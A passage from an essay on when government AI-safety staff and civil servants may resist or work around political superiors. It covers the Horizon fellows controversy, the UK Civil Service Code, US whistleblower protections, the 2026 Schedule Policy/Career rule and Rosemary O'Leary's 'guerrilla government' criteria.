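Collin Burns was removed, reportedly over his past work at Anthropic, as the worked example would predict when a leader judges an adviser by his suspected aims before hearing any advice. But given its dispute with Anthropic, the administration may have distrusted the company more than it feared anyone's views on safety. The removal therefore supports the claim that officials lose access when their superiors distrust them, but it doesn't show that Burns had any hidden aim.

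The controversy over privately funded fellows is the closest thing to a public test of the career advice. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, had placed AI fellows in Congress and in federal departments, including Defense, Homeland Security and State. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and is financed largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics feared that the fellows would turn policymakers' attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. They also worried about rules that would suit the leading AI companies. Horizon denied pushing an agenda.

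The reporting showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, which was fair for the public to know, but it did not show that any fellow had changed a decision against a superior's wishes. President Biden signed an executive order on AI later that month, but ChatGPT's success and the developers' own warnings had already made AI a higher political priority, and nothing suggests that he needed a fellow to persuade him. Most of the politicians involved probably belonged to the large group with no settled view.

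The arrangement was also legal, since US law lets agencies borrow people from nonprofits that keep paying them. The offices that accepted fellows could find out who funded them, so this was not secret infiltration. Still, an office that gets free expertise from a donor with strong opinions has some reason to wonder which subjects the experts will think important. The controversy may also have made the work harder for later fellows, because their colleagues had read about the funding.

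### What the rules allow

British civil servants work under the Civil Service Code, which the government must publish under a 2010 act. The Code requires them to advise ministers on the basis of the evidence and forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts. Once ministers have decided, officials must not "frustrate the implementation of policies" by declining to act. Officials who think an instruction breaks the Code can raise it with their managers and then with the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of ministers. If they still can't carry out the instruction, they have to resign.

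The Code therefore allows a tester at the British institute to tell Burnham that his policy is dangerous, and to give him all her evidence, before he makes a decision. Once he has decided, she may not slow down a task because she thinks he got it wrong.

US federal law protects whistleblowers who disclose evidence of certain problems, such as lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2012 it has also protected employees who disclose the censorship of research or technical information, if they reasonably believe the censorship involves one of these problems. It does not protect an employee who simply thinks a lawful policy is mistaken. Employees can't give classified findings to a newspaper, but they can take them to inspectors general and to Congress through official channels.

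An official who objects to an order to delete evidence that a model gives usable help with a biological weapon has a much better case for protection than one who objects to an order to delay publishing a routine comparison of models. The delay would probably count as a lawful policy choice.

The Constitution adds little protection for officials who dissent. *Guerrilla Statesmanship* traces how US courts limited that protection, moderately at first and then sharply. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court decided that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, a category that includes a tester's report.

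Job protection weakened further in early 2026, when the federal personnel office finalized Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career staff who influence policy. Trump created an earlier version in 2020, which Biden cancelled. National Law Review's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees* cites a White House estimate that the new category would cover about 50,000 of 2.1 million federal employees. The president decides which posts to include.

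According to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026), people in these posts can't appeal a suspension, demotion or dismissal to the board that normally hears such cases, and can't challenge the reclassification. They can still go to court over discrimination or retaliation. About 94% of more than 40,000 public comments opposed the plan, though commenters aren't a representative sample.

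The administration objects to the same conduct that worries critics of the AI fellows. Scott Kupor, who directs the personnel office, wrote that some employees "resist or slow-walk" a president's policies because nothing will happen to them, in a post quoted by FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule*. He told reporters that employees are free to disagree with the president's priorities but not to "actively thwart or undermine" them. The British Code draws nearly the same line, but the American official has much less chance of an independent hearing on whether she crossed it. Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, warned that the category could be used to replace experts with people who do whatever the president wants.

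The independent Office of Special Counsel normally investigates retaliation complaints, but each agency now handles those from its own reclassified staff. The deciding official may be the agency's general counsel, who can be a political appointee. National Law Review's *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) takes its title from this arrangement. If a senior official at the US center held a reclassified post and reported that the Commerce Department had suppressed a result, the department would decide whether it had retaliated against her.

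So far the change has affected fewer workers than estimated. Trump's first order, in June 2026, reclassified close to 8,000 workers (Bogardus 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). Agencies had one week to carry it out (Wagner 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). The category fits people who write guidance or brief political appointees better than people who run tests. If it were applied to the center, the senior staff who take findings to decision-makers would be the most exposed. Kupor is also a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so one person is involved in both AI policy and the rules for dismissing those who work on it.

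The administration has also fired people by citing only the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In June a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge, a step courts normally reserve for their most important cases (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October a district judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that such firings violate civil service law and the separation of powers. He wrote that the government's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (quoted in Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). If higher courts disagree with him, the remaining protections for career staff could do very little to stop a president from firing them.

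### When working around a superior is defensible

Rosemary O'Leary, who studies public administration, uses the term "guerrilla government" for officials working against their superiors' wishes, usually without going public. She first encountered it as a manager at a state environmental agency, when her boss shouted at her to fire her most creative employee, who had been leaking data and working secretly with environmental groups.

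O'Leary's cases vary a lot. In the 1980s, scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency's Seattle office planned a common strategy without their appointed bosses' knowledge and did not carry out orders they disagreed with. Claude Ferguson, a forest ranger, joined a lawsuit against his own agency for letting off-road vehicles into a national forest. Four scientists in Nevada secretly promoted a law to secure water for wetlands and got it through Congress, although their superiors had testified against it. The four could at least claim that elected legislators had ended up agreeing with them. But O'Leary also found people who stalled permits out of spite, and she thinks that many guerrillas fail to see how their cause fits with everything else a government has to do.

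She lists questions for officials to ask before they take this route. Is the harm immediate, permanent and irreversible, or is there time for a more open approach? Is the planned action legal? Are superiors entitled to decide the matter? Has the official tried every reasonable alternative? Would it be better to act openly, or to approach sympathetic legislators before the press? The last question is "Am I correct?"

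Suppose a tester at the US center finds that a new model gives usable help with making a pathogen, and a White House aide suggests leaving this out of a summary. The harm could be permanent, especially if the developer is about to publish the model for anyone to download. She should ask for the instruction in writing, tell her director, and then go to the inspector general or to a member of Congress who can lawfully see the result. If the aide only wants to delay a routine comparison of coding skills by a month, the decision belongs to her superiors and she should accept it.

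The nuclear staff who doubted emergency cooling in 1971 would have done fairly well on this list, because they objected internally before any of them testified at a public hearing. Staff in AI offices rarely have a comparable hearing at which to testify.

O'Leary finds that guerrilla activity grows when staff have few ways to object internally, when speaking up is riskier than acting secretly, when the issue touches deeply held values, and when quitting would harm the cause. Several of these conditions seem to hold at the US center, where leaders have halted publication and former officials feared reprisals against current staff. There is no evidence that anyone still working there has resisted in secret, but leaders who want to prevent it should probably make open disagreement safer. Of the 216 current and former managers O'Leary surveyed, 213 thought well-managed dissent was essential to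 a healthy organization. *Leading with dissent* (Cox, 2025) also concludes that leaders who encourage dissent and listen to it may face less guerrilla activity.

"Am I correct?" is the hardest question for AI testers to answer. Ferguson could see what vehicles had done to a forest, but a tester who breaks the rules to warn about the next model is usually relying on a forecast. Even the directors of the British institute told the Prime Minister that the path of AI development was highly uncertain. Testers therefore have good reason to make sure a leader hears their warning, but only a weak reason to overrule her after she has heard it.
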